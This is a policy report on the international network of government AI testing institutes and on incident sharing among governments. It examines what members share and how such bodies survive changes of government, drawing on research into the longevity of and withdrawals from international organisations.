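# How international AI testing and incident-sharing networks hold up when governments change

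## The networks, their members and what they share

Since 2024 a group of governments has been testing advanced AI systems together, and some of them have begun to warn one another when such systems cause harm. They coordinate the joint testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the testing network). Nine countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. No single body handles incident sharing, which means passing on reports about AI systems that caused harm or came close to it. In November 2026 nine national leaders and nine company heads were still considering whether a cooperation mechanism for incident sharing would help, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

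Most of these arrangements are voluntary. They also rely on the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based and where AI policy has changed several times since January 2025.

### What an AI institute does

Members of the testing network take part through their AI institutes, which are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI systems. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the model to Britain, where the government announced a taskforce on the most advanced systems in April 2023 and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards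 hold. An evaluation might measure how much a system helps someone planning a chemical or biological attack. The institutes also do research, draft standards and bring governments, companies and scientists together.

In a recent test, UK AISI had AI models try to break into Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's computer network that the institute had spent five months building. Two OpenAI models succeeded the first time the institute used the test, one of them in just over five hours, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The simulated company had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Such tests take a lot of expert time and can quickly become too easy, which is one reason for institutes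 to divide the work.

The early institutes have no regulatory powers and depend on companies for access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to their new models before and after release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding. The exception is the European Union, whose AI Office regulates the Union's AI market and also has a unit that does the work of an AI institute.

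The testing centres' budgets do not match where the AI industry is located. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The US centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

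### From Seoul to San Francisco

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. A month later, at an AI summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and said they might exchange information about what models can do and where they fail, monitor AI harms and safety incidents, and build tests and data sets jointly. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government signed for Britain and lost office that summer, but its Labour successor took up Britain's seat in the network.

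The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had announced the network at Seoul. In September her department and the State Department set its first meeting for 20 and 21 November in San Francisco. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the US testing centre, published the dates in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The meeting opened fifteen days after Donald Trump's election victory, when the administration that organised it had two months left in office.

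The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it did not sign at Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own, and China neither signed nor is a member. The US institute was the first chair. The same ten were still members in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by which time the network had been renamed and Britain was its coordinator.

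The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work. The members would advance research on the risks and capabilities of AI systems, look for shared ways to interpret tests, and help countries in all regions take part. They would also work towards common testing practices, possibly with joint exercises and an exchange of results from their own evaluations. Incidents do not appear, although the leaders at Seoul had put them on their list. The network therefore began as a place to compare tests, with no stated task of passing on warnings.

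### What kind of body it is

The founders call the network a "forum". Their mission statement needs no ratification by parliaments and sets no membership fee, voting rule or procedure for leaving. It uses the verbs "plan", "intend" and "hope", and it qualifies each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute decides what to share.

The founders also did not create a common fund, so any donor could stop its funding without asking the others. The launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made images used for fraud or abuse, but NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* attributes every part of that sum to a particular donor. The United States designated $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years through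 its own institute's programme, and Australia counted the yearly spending of its national science agency. Two foundations and a fund with industry backing supplied the rest.

The network has no power over companies either. If its members agree that a model is dangerous, the developer doesn't have to do anything until a government acts under its own law. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to act, but an institute without regulatory powers can only advise.

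Each member also has its own reasons for taking part. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the British minister described public trust as the foundation of progress (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). NIST's account of the same meeting, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), lists the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence.

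The members' shared interests are mostly practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies do not want to arrange access in many different ways or go through repeated evaluations that yield the same evidence. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that cooperation helps the institutes' scarce staff avoid duplicating one another's research and lowers the risk that developers move to wherever standards are weakest. But she adds that some duplication is healthy in a young science, and that institutes that all adopt one approach may all miss the same flaw.

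### Other bodies in the field

Several other arrangements overlap with the testing network, though none exists to test models before release. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, monitors AI incidents through news reports and works on common terms for describing them. The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023, has a framework through which companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but its leaders left the process out of their summit texts a month later, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

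The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. Its mandate came from the countries at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Later summits in Seoul, Paris and India gave leaders a chance to make joint declarations and the institutes a chance to meet.

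The United Nations has its own scientific panel of 40 members from all regions, which presented its first report in July 2026. The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the panel to the testing network so that more of the world has a say in what the institutes measure.

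### What passes between members

Institutes can exchange methods, software, published results, unpublished results, incident reports and access to unreleased models, listed here roughly from least to most sensitive. Thurnherr suggests asking whether sharing a piece of information would expose a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If the answer to both is no, she thinks the British and American institutes should share it by default. If either answer is a clear yes, she thinks they should keep it out of the network, but could perhaps share it with one trusted ally. They would decide all other cases individually.

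This is one researcher's proposal. In February 2026, the members had not yet agreed on what to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

**Methods** are the easiest to share. The network's first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains to outside evaluators how to define what a test should measure, choose among existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), run the test, and look for errors in the results. It covers tests that software can mark, but not deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards or most of what is particular to testing AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. Detailed methods can be sensitive. To find the most that a model can do, evaluators reword their prompts and adjust the model's settings until it performs at its best, and full instructions for drawing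 out dangerous abilities would be as useful to an attacker as to another institute. Thurnherr would therefore share general standards by default but require a decision before sharing detailed methods.

**Software** carries little risk in her scheme. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are testing tools that come with many public benchmarks, so an institute can start testing without first writing its own system.

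**Published results** are open to everyone, but a score alone is of little use to another institute. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. That model might score anywhere between 74% and 89% on similar questions, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Small differences in how institutes run a test can also change the score, as members found in their first joint exercise in 2024.

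Membership begins to matter with **unpublished results**. The Canadian institute would vary the detail by reader. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted governments and evaluation networks could get more under suitable controls, and the developer might need a full account of the weaknesses. A working technique for getting round a model's safeguards could go to the developer or to members of the testing network over a secure channel, but not into a publication. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share test results once a model is on the market, but would not give them to the network before release. A leak before release could help the developer's competitors, and a company that has lost trust in an institute may tell it less.

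**Incident reports** are more useful as warnings when they are detailed, but the same details can show an attacker where to strike. Thurnherr has no objection to members discussing what should count as an incident, but she opposes sharing detailed reports of cyberattacks on the leading AI companies, which could expose weaknesses and make it easier to steal a model. She also doubts that the network is the right place for such reports. The signatories of the Paris declaration nevertheless saw value in governments sharing timely information about serious incidents. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the declaration.

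**Access to unreleased models** is the most sensitive of the listed items that institutes actually receive. Thurnherr would keep it out of the network, along with the models' underlying code and data. Access normally comes from a company, not a fellow institute, but the company's home government can still block it. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure, which cut off UK AISI. By mid-October the administration had reversed that policy, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

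An institute that already has a copy of Inspect can keep using it even if US or British policy changes, but it has to request access again for the next unreleased model. Some of these exchanges may therefore continue when a member's government changes its mind, while others may not.

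## What it means for a network to survive

Survival can mean at least four things for a testing network. If the AI institutes stopped exchanging test results but kept writing joint guidance, whether the network had survived would depend on which meaning was used.

| Sense of survival | The network survives if | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | nobody has left | The published list of members, and any notices of withdrawal |
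| Participation | members still take part | Who attends meetings and at what rank, and which institutes run joint tests or sign joint papers |
| Output | the work still gets done | The number and kind of joint tests, guidance documents and shared results, compared with earlier years |
| Purpose | the work still serves the founders' aims | The subjects of recent tests and statements, compared with the founding mission statement |

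Membership is the easiest aspect of survival to check, but it is weak evidence of the others. The testing network charges no fee, so a government that has lost interest can remain a member at almost no cost.

Participation and output have to be judged against a baseline. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past. She calls it stagnation when meetings continue but output falls. New kinds of output suggest change, and a lasting fall in both meetings and output is decline. More meetings without more output are harder to interpret, because members may be meeting out of routine or preparing a reform. The testing network has barely two years of history to use as a baseline.

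A network may produce little because governments won't authorise the work, or because they want it done but lack the staff. Gray advises finding out which is the cause before attempting a reform. More money would help an institute that is short of experts, but it can't replace a minister's permission.

An organisation can also be productive at something its founders did not intend. West African governments set up the regional bloc ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it never did much to liberalise trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) reports that it has since built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. ECOWAS is still productive, but it hardly serves its original purpose. The testing network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. That is a reason to check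 whether its purpose has changed, but it doesn't show that it has, since institutes could run the same tests under either name.

### Three hard cases

**Everyone stays, but nobody shares results.** Whether the network is still productive depends on which of its founding tasks one counts. If it still produced useful guidance, it would be serving as a forum for methods but not as a way to share results. If it produced nothing, it would be what Gray (2018) calls a "zombie", an organisation that keeps its offices open and holds some meetings but makes little progress towards its goals.

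An international body that no longer does its main job can still be worth keeping. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic bloc, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over the presidency. An attempt to revive it in 2001 failed, and its members did not meet in full again until 2012, after the Arab Spring. The OEEC, which coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe, lost its main task in the 1950s but kept meeting, and its members used it to negotiate its transformation into the OECD in 1961. Gray points out in a 2026 brief that a dormant body preserves contacts and procedures at little expense until politics change. But a dormant testing network would not test the models that companies released in the meantime.

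**If a large member leaves and output continues**, the network has survived in output but not in membership. There is partial evidence on how often this happens. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined withdrawals from 532 organisations, mainly between 1909 and 2014. On average, a withdrawal did not raise the risk that the organisation would close. A founding member's exit did raise that risk, but an economically powerful state's exit was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. The United States is both a founder of the testing network and its largest economy, so these findings do not clearly predict what would happen if it left.

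The kind of output that continues also matters. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pledge more and kept working (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*). Other donors' money could replace American money. But if a departing institute had supplied expertise or access that nobody else had, the remaining institutes might publish as many papers as before while leaving out the hardest tests, and a count of papers would not show the loss.

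**The body closes and another takes over its task.** Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) explains in *Death of international organizations* that international lawyers decide whether the new body is a continuation of the old one by how much has changed. The Union of American Republics became the Organization of American States in 1948 with much the same members and role, so lawyers treat the two as one continuous organisation. The League of Nations and the United Nations differed too much, so lawyers treat the League as having ended and the UN as its successor. The testing network kept the same ten members when it changed its name, so by this test it is still the same body unless its mandate also changed deeply.

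For a testing network, the time it takes for another body to take over the work matters too. Governments set up a secretariat in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs, but its work stopped during the First World War. Others resumed the effort between the wars, and the World Health Organization took on the task after 1948. The work outlasted the secretariat, but with long interruptions, and a government that needs a warning about a dangerous model can't wait that long.

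### How long international organisations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that of 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Many political scientists had assumed that such organisations rarely close. Successors replaced 61, member states dissolved 58, and 48 ended through inactivity. Another 40 merged with other organisations or became part of them, and four ended when their founding treaties expired.

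The organisations that ended had lasted an average of 23 years. Debre and Dijkstra put median survival at about 65 years. The two figures are compatible because the median also accounts for organisations that are still running. They drew a sample of 150 from a list of 534, balanced it by region and policy field, and added a few prominent bodies such as the UN. By 2014, 89 were still operating, 36 had died, successors had replaced 16, and nine had merged into existing organisations.

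Both studies count an organisation as surviving until it formally ends or goes about ten years without a meeting or other activity. A body that stopped work today could therefore count as surviving until late 2036.

Gray's 2018 study applies a stricter test to 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counts an organisation as alive in a given year only if it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard economic model predicts. The model uses factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and a shared language. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Many other things also affect trade, so this is a crude measure of an organisation's work, but it identifies idle organisations that the other two studies count as survivors.

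To find out what distinguishes the survivors, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Debre and Dijkstra used a Cox proportional hazards model. It estimates the risk that an organisation will end at a given age, and how far each characteristic raises or lowers that risk:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here *h₀(t)* is the baseline risk at age *t*, each *x* is a characteristic such as the number of members, and each *b* is its estimated effect. A negative *b* means a lower risk.

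Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that each additional member is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of an organisation ending (the coefficient is −0.032, and exp(−0.032) ≈ 0.97). However, she counted members at the end of an organisation's life, and she warns that successful organisations may attract more members. Debre and Dijkstra counted members year by year and found no significant effect.

The First World War allows a cleaner comparison, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni could use membership figures from before the war. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, the 31 that survived had an average of 14 members, and the 16 that did not had an average of seven. But many of those 16 were European regional bodies, which were both small and in the middle of the war.

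**Staff.** Staff size was the strongest predictor of whether an organisation died in Debre and Dijkstra's results. Depending on the model, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of a smaller one. Only four large organisations in their sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. Staff can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money. But powerful governments may give more staff to organisations they already want to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra leave open which explanation is right. They lacked exact staff numbers for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed, and coded a body as small if they found no sign of a large staff in the literature. This may exaggerate the effect.

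Gray looked at the quality of staff rather than their number. Her rough measure was the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for working in the city where an organisation has its headquarters. Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and organisations whose officials could act independently were more likely to be alive.

Staff size may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of outside shocks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies them as a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members, economic decline or shifts in power, and argue that such shocks mainly end small organisations without a large secretariat.

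**Flexibility.** Treaty drafters often include withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures or loosely worded mandates so that an organisation can adapt. Debre and Dijkstra found no evidence that any of these affected survival. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of death in their first years and a lower risk after about a decade. About three-quarters of the organisations had amendment and withdrawal clauses, so the study had few without them for comparison and could have missed a modest benefit. The other two studies did not test such clauses.

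Organisations are most at risk of dying in their early decades. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 22% of deaths came within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty. Gray found no significant link between an organisation's age and whether it was alive, a zombie or dead. Older organisations may therefore be less likely to close but no more likely to stay active.

### Does this apply to an informal network?

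The three studies cover organisations with a secretariat, usually founded by treaty, whereas the testing network has neither a secretariat nor a treaty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out informal institutions partly because it is hard to say when they end. An informal institution may stop influencing what governments do without the kind of formal decision that members can take to close a treaty body.

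*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) studies 149 informal intergovernmental organisations, defined as groups of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly, with openly shared expectations but no treaty or secretariat. Examples include the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative's members decide case by case whether to join an exercise, and its membership had grown sevenfold by 2020.

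Vabulas and Snidal call such bodies "remarkably durable" and suggest low costs and flexibility as reasons. This is encouraging for the testing network, which is also loosely organised, but it may not belong in their category. They exclude networks of lower-level officials who deal mainly with technical questions and cannot make broad political commitments. National leaders endorsed the idea of the testing network at Seoul, but technical institutes do its work.

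Vabulas and Snidal's evidence on durability also has limits. They acknowledge that their list may favour established bodies with a paper trail, so it may miss short-lived ones. Most of the bodies are also young. Manulak and Snidal report in *The Supply of Informal International Governance* that the number of informal organisations has grown from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while the number of formal ones has grown only from 320 to 340. Many informal bodies have therefore not yet reached the age at which formal ones most often close.

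Even basic findings about informal organisations depend on how they are defined. Vabulas and Snidal find that informal organisations tend to have fewer members than formal ones. *The new terrain of global governance*, which counts as informal any international organisation founded on a non-binding document, finds the two kinds similar in size.

The reasons behind the findings on formal bodies may be more useful here than the percentages. If large secretariats help organisations survive because their employees defend them, the testing network lacks that protection, since its work is done by employees of national institutes, who answer to their own governments. If organisations are vulnerable in their early years because they have not yet formed habits and expertise, the network is still young enough to be at risk.

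An AI testing network's technical subject might help it survive. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, technical and scientific organisations had about a 40% lower risk of ending than economic ones, and when they did end, a successor or merger partner often continued the work. Security organisations were more likely to end without a successor. She thinks technical bodies last because of their practical value and low political profile. AI testing has practical value, but it also covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, and governments treat access to the most capable models as a matter of national security.

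A European railway conference founded in 1882 had a similar mixture of tasks. It set common technical standards so that rolling stock could cross borders, but armies also moved troops by rail. The conference formally survived the First World War and gained members, but rivalry between France and Germany had left it practically deadlocked since 1914, and it dissolved in 1938.

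## Why governments withdraw, and when new leaders stay in

People who worry that an election could break up the testing network assume that new leaders want different things from their predecessors, that leaving has few consequences, and that few people object to a withdrawal because the benefits of staying are hard to see. If all three assumptions are true, every change of government in a member country puts that country's membership at risk.

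Yet the United States, Canada, South Korea and Japan all changed leaders after the network was founded in November 2024, and all four were still members in July 2026. Either the premises are weaker than they look, or twenty months is too short to test them.

### What new leaders change

Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that new leaders are more likely to change foreign policy if they depend on different groups of supporters from the last leader. They tested this on military alliances, UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Their data cover countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018 (Mattes 2023, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*).

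They found the expected pattern in all four areas, although for sanctions it appeared only when they excluded the United States, whose sanctions policy is unusually stable. Outside trade, democracies changed course less than other states. Mattes gives two reasons: a democratic leader needs a large coalition, which usually overlaps with the predecessor's, and parliaments, courts and civil servants can block or delay a change. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member.

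The testing network has less of this protection, because no parliament had to ratify its mission statement. UN voting is the most similar of the four areas, because governments also control it directly and few voters follow it. Democracies were steadier there too, so overlapping coalitions may help even where parliament has no say.

Mattes adds that polarisation could weaken the pattern, since a new government may undo a policy just because the other side made it. Her data end in 2018, so they can't show how far this has already happened.

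### How often governments leave, and why

Withdrawal from international organisations is rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organisations. Organisations do not report departures to any common register, so the researchers used news archives and the organisations' own records. Their Good Authority article, *Good to know exiting an international organization*, reports that the withdrawals came from only 90 of the organisations, and that a country left one in about 2% of the years studied.

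Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's first statistical study, from 2019, covered about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945. It compared memberships that ended in a given year with memberships that continued. The main predictors of withdrawal were how far a government's preferences diverged from those of other members, and contagion, meaning that one country's exit makes another's more likely. In 2024, they recalled that levels of democracy in the country and in the organisation also mattered.

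Their later work also linked withdrawal to declining power. A country that is losing influence has a reason to press its demands now, while a rising one can wait. This fits their broader argument that governments mostly use exit to bargain. They estimate that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, and that governments did not follow through on about 90% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, but the country stayed after winning lower costs.

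A threat to withdraw would achieve less in the testing network, which has no dues to reduce and no binding rules to renegotiate. A government that dislikes part of the work can decline to do it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas stress that most exits from international organizations are one-offs. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed by 2017, but such a cluster may only mean that several countries share a grievance. Several whaling nations, for instance, left the International Whaling Commission because they disliked the same policies. One exit is more likely to prompt others when the first country to leave is economically or politically powerful. In the testing network, an American exit is therefore the most likely to lead others to leave.

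Nationalism is a more disputed cause. The two researchers found no link between nationalism and withdrawal from 1975 to 2014, partly because many nationalist governments never withdraw. The political scientist Choi objected that they had measured the nationalism of states and parties, when an individual leader's views can be decisive. The researchers replied that legislatures and withdrawal procedures usually prevent leaders from acting alone. Choi's objection applies more strongly to the testing network, where a leader would face few such constraints.

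None of these percentages applies directly to the network, because the dataset leaves out informal bodies, even the G7, as do the studies of how long organisations last. The dataset also does not record cases where a government merely stops sending staff to meetings.

### What leaving costs

Countries that leave a treaty or an international organisation may find it harder to make agreements afterwards. In their 2024 review, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite Bakaki and Böhmelt, who found that countries that left an economic organisation were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year. They also cite Schmidt, who found that states that withdraw from treaties get a reputation for inconsistency, and other members then ratify fewer treaties with them.

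A member would risk less by leaving the testing network. It would break no legal promise, and it could keep any separate agreements with other institutes. Canada, for example, has agreements with Britain, Australia and South Korea, so it would keep some contacts if it left. Leaving is therefore easy, but staying is just as easy, so a dissatisfied government has little reason to leave formally.

About half of the countries that withdrew from an international organisation later returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Ronald Reagan and rejoined under George W. Bush in 2003. It left again in 2018, came back in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. Its second absence lasted five years, longer than any of the AI institutes has existed.

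### Who notices the benefits

Some benefits of AI testing are now easy to see. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said afterwards that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

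But this interest was in one national institute. The network is an obscure technical body with few defenders at home, and few voters would notice if its own work on common methods stopped. That matters if *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021) is right that domestic politics affects whether a disagreement among members ends in withdrawal.

The American withdrawals of January 2026 suggest that a little-known network is not much safer for being obscure, though it might have few enemies, since a politician gains little by attacking something voters have never heard of. The bodies that the Trump administration chose to leave included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories.

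### The American list of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The order followed a review he had commissioned on 4 February 2025, which required the Secretary of State to examine every treaty the country is party to and every intergovernmental organisation it belongs to and supports.

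Trump said he was withdrawing because taking part in these bodies was "contrary to the interests of the United States". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or committed to agendas at odds with American interests (Karsu, *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*, 2026). The legal scholar Jean Galbraith points out in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the administration did not explain its objection to each body. Many of the bodies work on climate and the environment, and others on development, gender, democracy or the rule of law.

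The number 66 makes the break look larger than it was in some respects. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition, which requires a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, only six of the bodies are formal intergovernmental organisations, out of about 90 to which the United States belongs. Even six would be unprecedented, however, because the country had never left more than two in one year. The researchers note that Trump did not pull out of the bodies where the United States has most power, such as the World Bank. (The UN University, which published their 2026 brief, is itself on the list.)

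Three of the bodies deal with cyber threats or related security problems:

- **The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise** helps countries build up their cyber defences. The United States was a founding member in 2015, according to HSToday's *White House to Withdraw From Global Forum on Cyber Expertise* (2026).
- **The Freedom Online Coalition** is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.
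- **The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats** helps governments respond to hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage and disinformation. The United States was a founding member and had been "fully engaged" in its activities since 2017, according to the centre, Hybrid CoE.

The U.S. administration says cybersecurity is still a priority, according to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*. A government can therefore leave a forum even when it cares about the subject and has participated actively.

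No AI body is on the list, so the administration had evidently not decided to leave the testing network by early January, a month after the network met in San Diego. It may never have considered the question, because the review covered intergovernmental organisations and officials may not have counted an informal network of institutes among them. But being informal did not guarantee that a body would be spared, since the list includes loose groups such as the Global Counterterrorism Forum. Trump also wrote that he was still considering further findings from the review, so more withdrawals could follow. The list covers only formal exits and does not show how much work the United States does in the bodies where it remains.

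The order was an instruction to begin leaving, and some organisations require a waiting period during which a government can change its mind. Galbraith thinks a later president could rejoin any body on the list that still exists.

### Members that changed leaders and stayed

**Britain** has changed prime ministers twice since the Seoul summit. Labour took office under Keir Starmer in July 2024 and kept the institute that the Conservatives had created. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to serious risks with security implications, leaving out bias and free speech. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in 2026. On 24 October his government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). In the preceding months, security incidents involving OpenAI and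 Anthropic models had added to pressure on governments.

In **Canada**, Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, as prime minister in March 2025. Carney appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who promoted rapid adoption of AI and decided not to revive the AI bill that had stalled under Trudeau. But the new government continued to support research and testing. The Canadian institute kept its name and promised $1 million for a British-led research project on making AI systems safe and reliable, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

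**South Korea** is a harder test because power passed to the opposition. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president in June 2025, after the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was removed. In July 2026 the Korean institute, still called the AI Safety Institute, agreed to exchange information on risks and evaluations with its Canadian counterpart. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), the Korean institute's director described it as a "sherpa" rather than a regulator.

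In **Japan**, Sanae Takaichi succeeded Shigeru Ishiba, of the same party, as prime minister in October 2025. Japan was still in the network in July 2026 and signed the Paris declaration that November. This is evidence of continued political support, but it does not show whether the Japanese institute has the money or staff to do as much as before.

By Leeds and Mattes's reasoning, several of these cases are weak tests of whether institutes survive a change of government. Carney, Burnham and Takaichi came from their predecessors' parties and relied on many of the same voters, so continuity was likely anyway. Only Britain in 2024 and South Korea in 2025 replaced the governing party and kept their institutes. Demand for AI testing also grew over the same period as the models became more dangerous, giving new leaders of any party a reason to keep their institutes.

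### The partnership between Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced their AI partnership on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The ministers responsible were Michelle Donelan, a Conservative, and François-Philippe Champagne, a Liberal. Canada had not yet set up its AI safety institute. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) was a statement of intent, and the two countries hoped to follow it with a more detailed memorandum.

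Donelan's party lost power about six weeks later, and Trudeau left office the following March. In June 2025 Starmer and Carney named AI safety as one of their main areas of cooperation. That December their ministers signed a memorandum on digital government, and both countries said their AI institutes would continue to work together, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025). In a June 2026 answer to Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British AI minister, Narayan, said the collaboration was continuing.

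After Burnham took office, he and Carney discussed AI and other shared interests in a call, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. The two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026. The renewed text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), differs from the original in several ways.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Share expertise to support each other's evaluations | Hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and test methods; explore coordinated evaluations |
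| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
| Computing power | Share resources, including the British institute's priority access to a national facility | No specific commitment |
| Standards | Exchange information on each country's work | Work together on compatible AI security standards |
| Sensitive information | No specific channel | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate |
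| United States | Joint research with the US institute | No mention of the US institute |

The partnership became more specific about testing and focused more on security. The governments had promised staff secondments, but two years later they were only "exploring" exchanges. Computing had moved at least partly to separate agreements, including one on supercomputing in December 2025.

The renewal also did not make the two countries independent of the United States. The most sensitive reports may still pass through channels shared with Washington under Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the testing network's ten members are outside Five Eyes.

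The partnership survived three changes of prime minister, only one of which brought a different party to power. Ministers and officials kept reaffirming it, often as a small part of a broader agreement on trade or technology. These reaffirmations gave each new government a reason to review the partnership and a chance to change its content without ending it.

### New policies from the same government

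A government can also change course without an election. Canada left three international organisations, including the UN's tourism agency, to save money after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, when Stephen Harper had been prime minister for several years. A study that looked only for new leaders would miss that cause.

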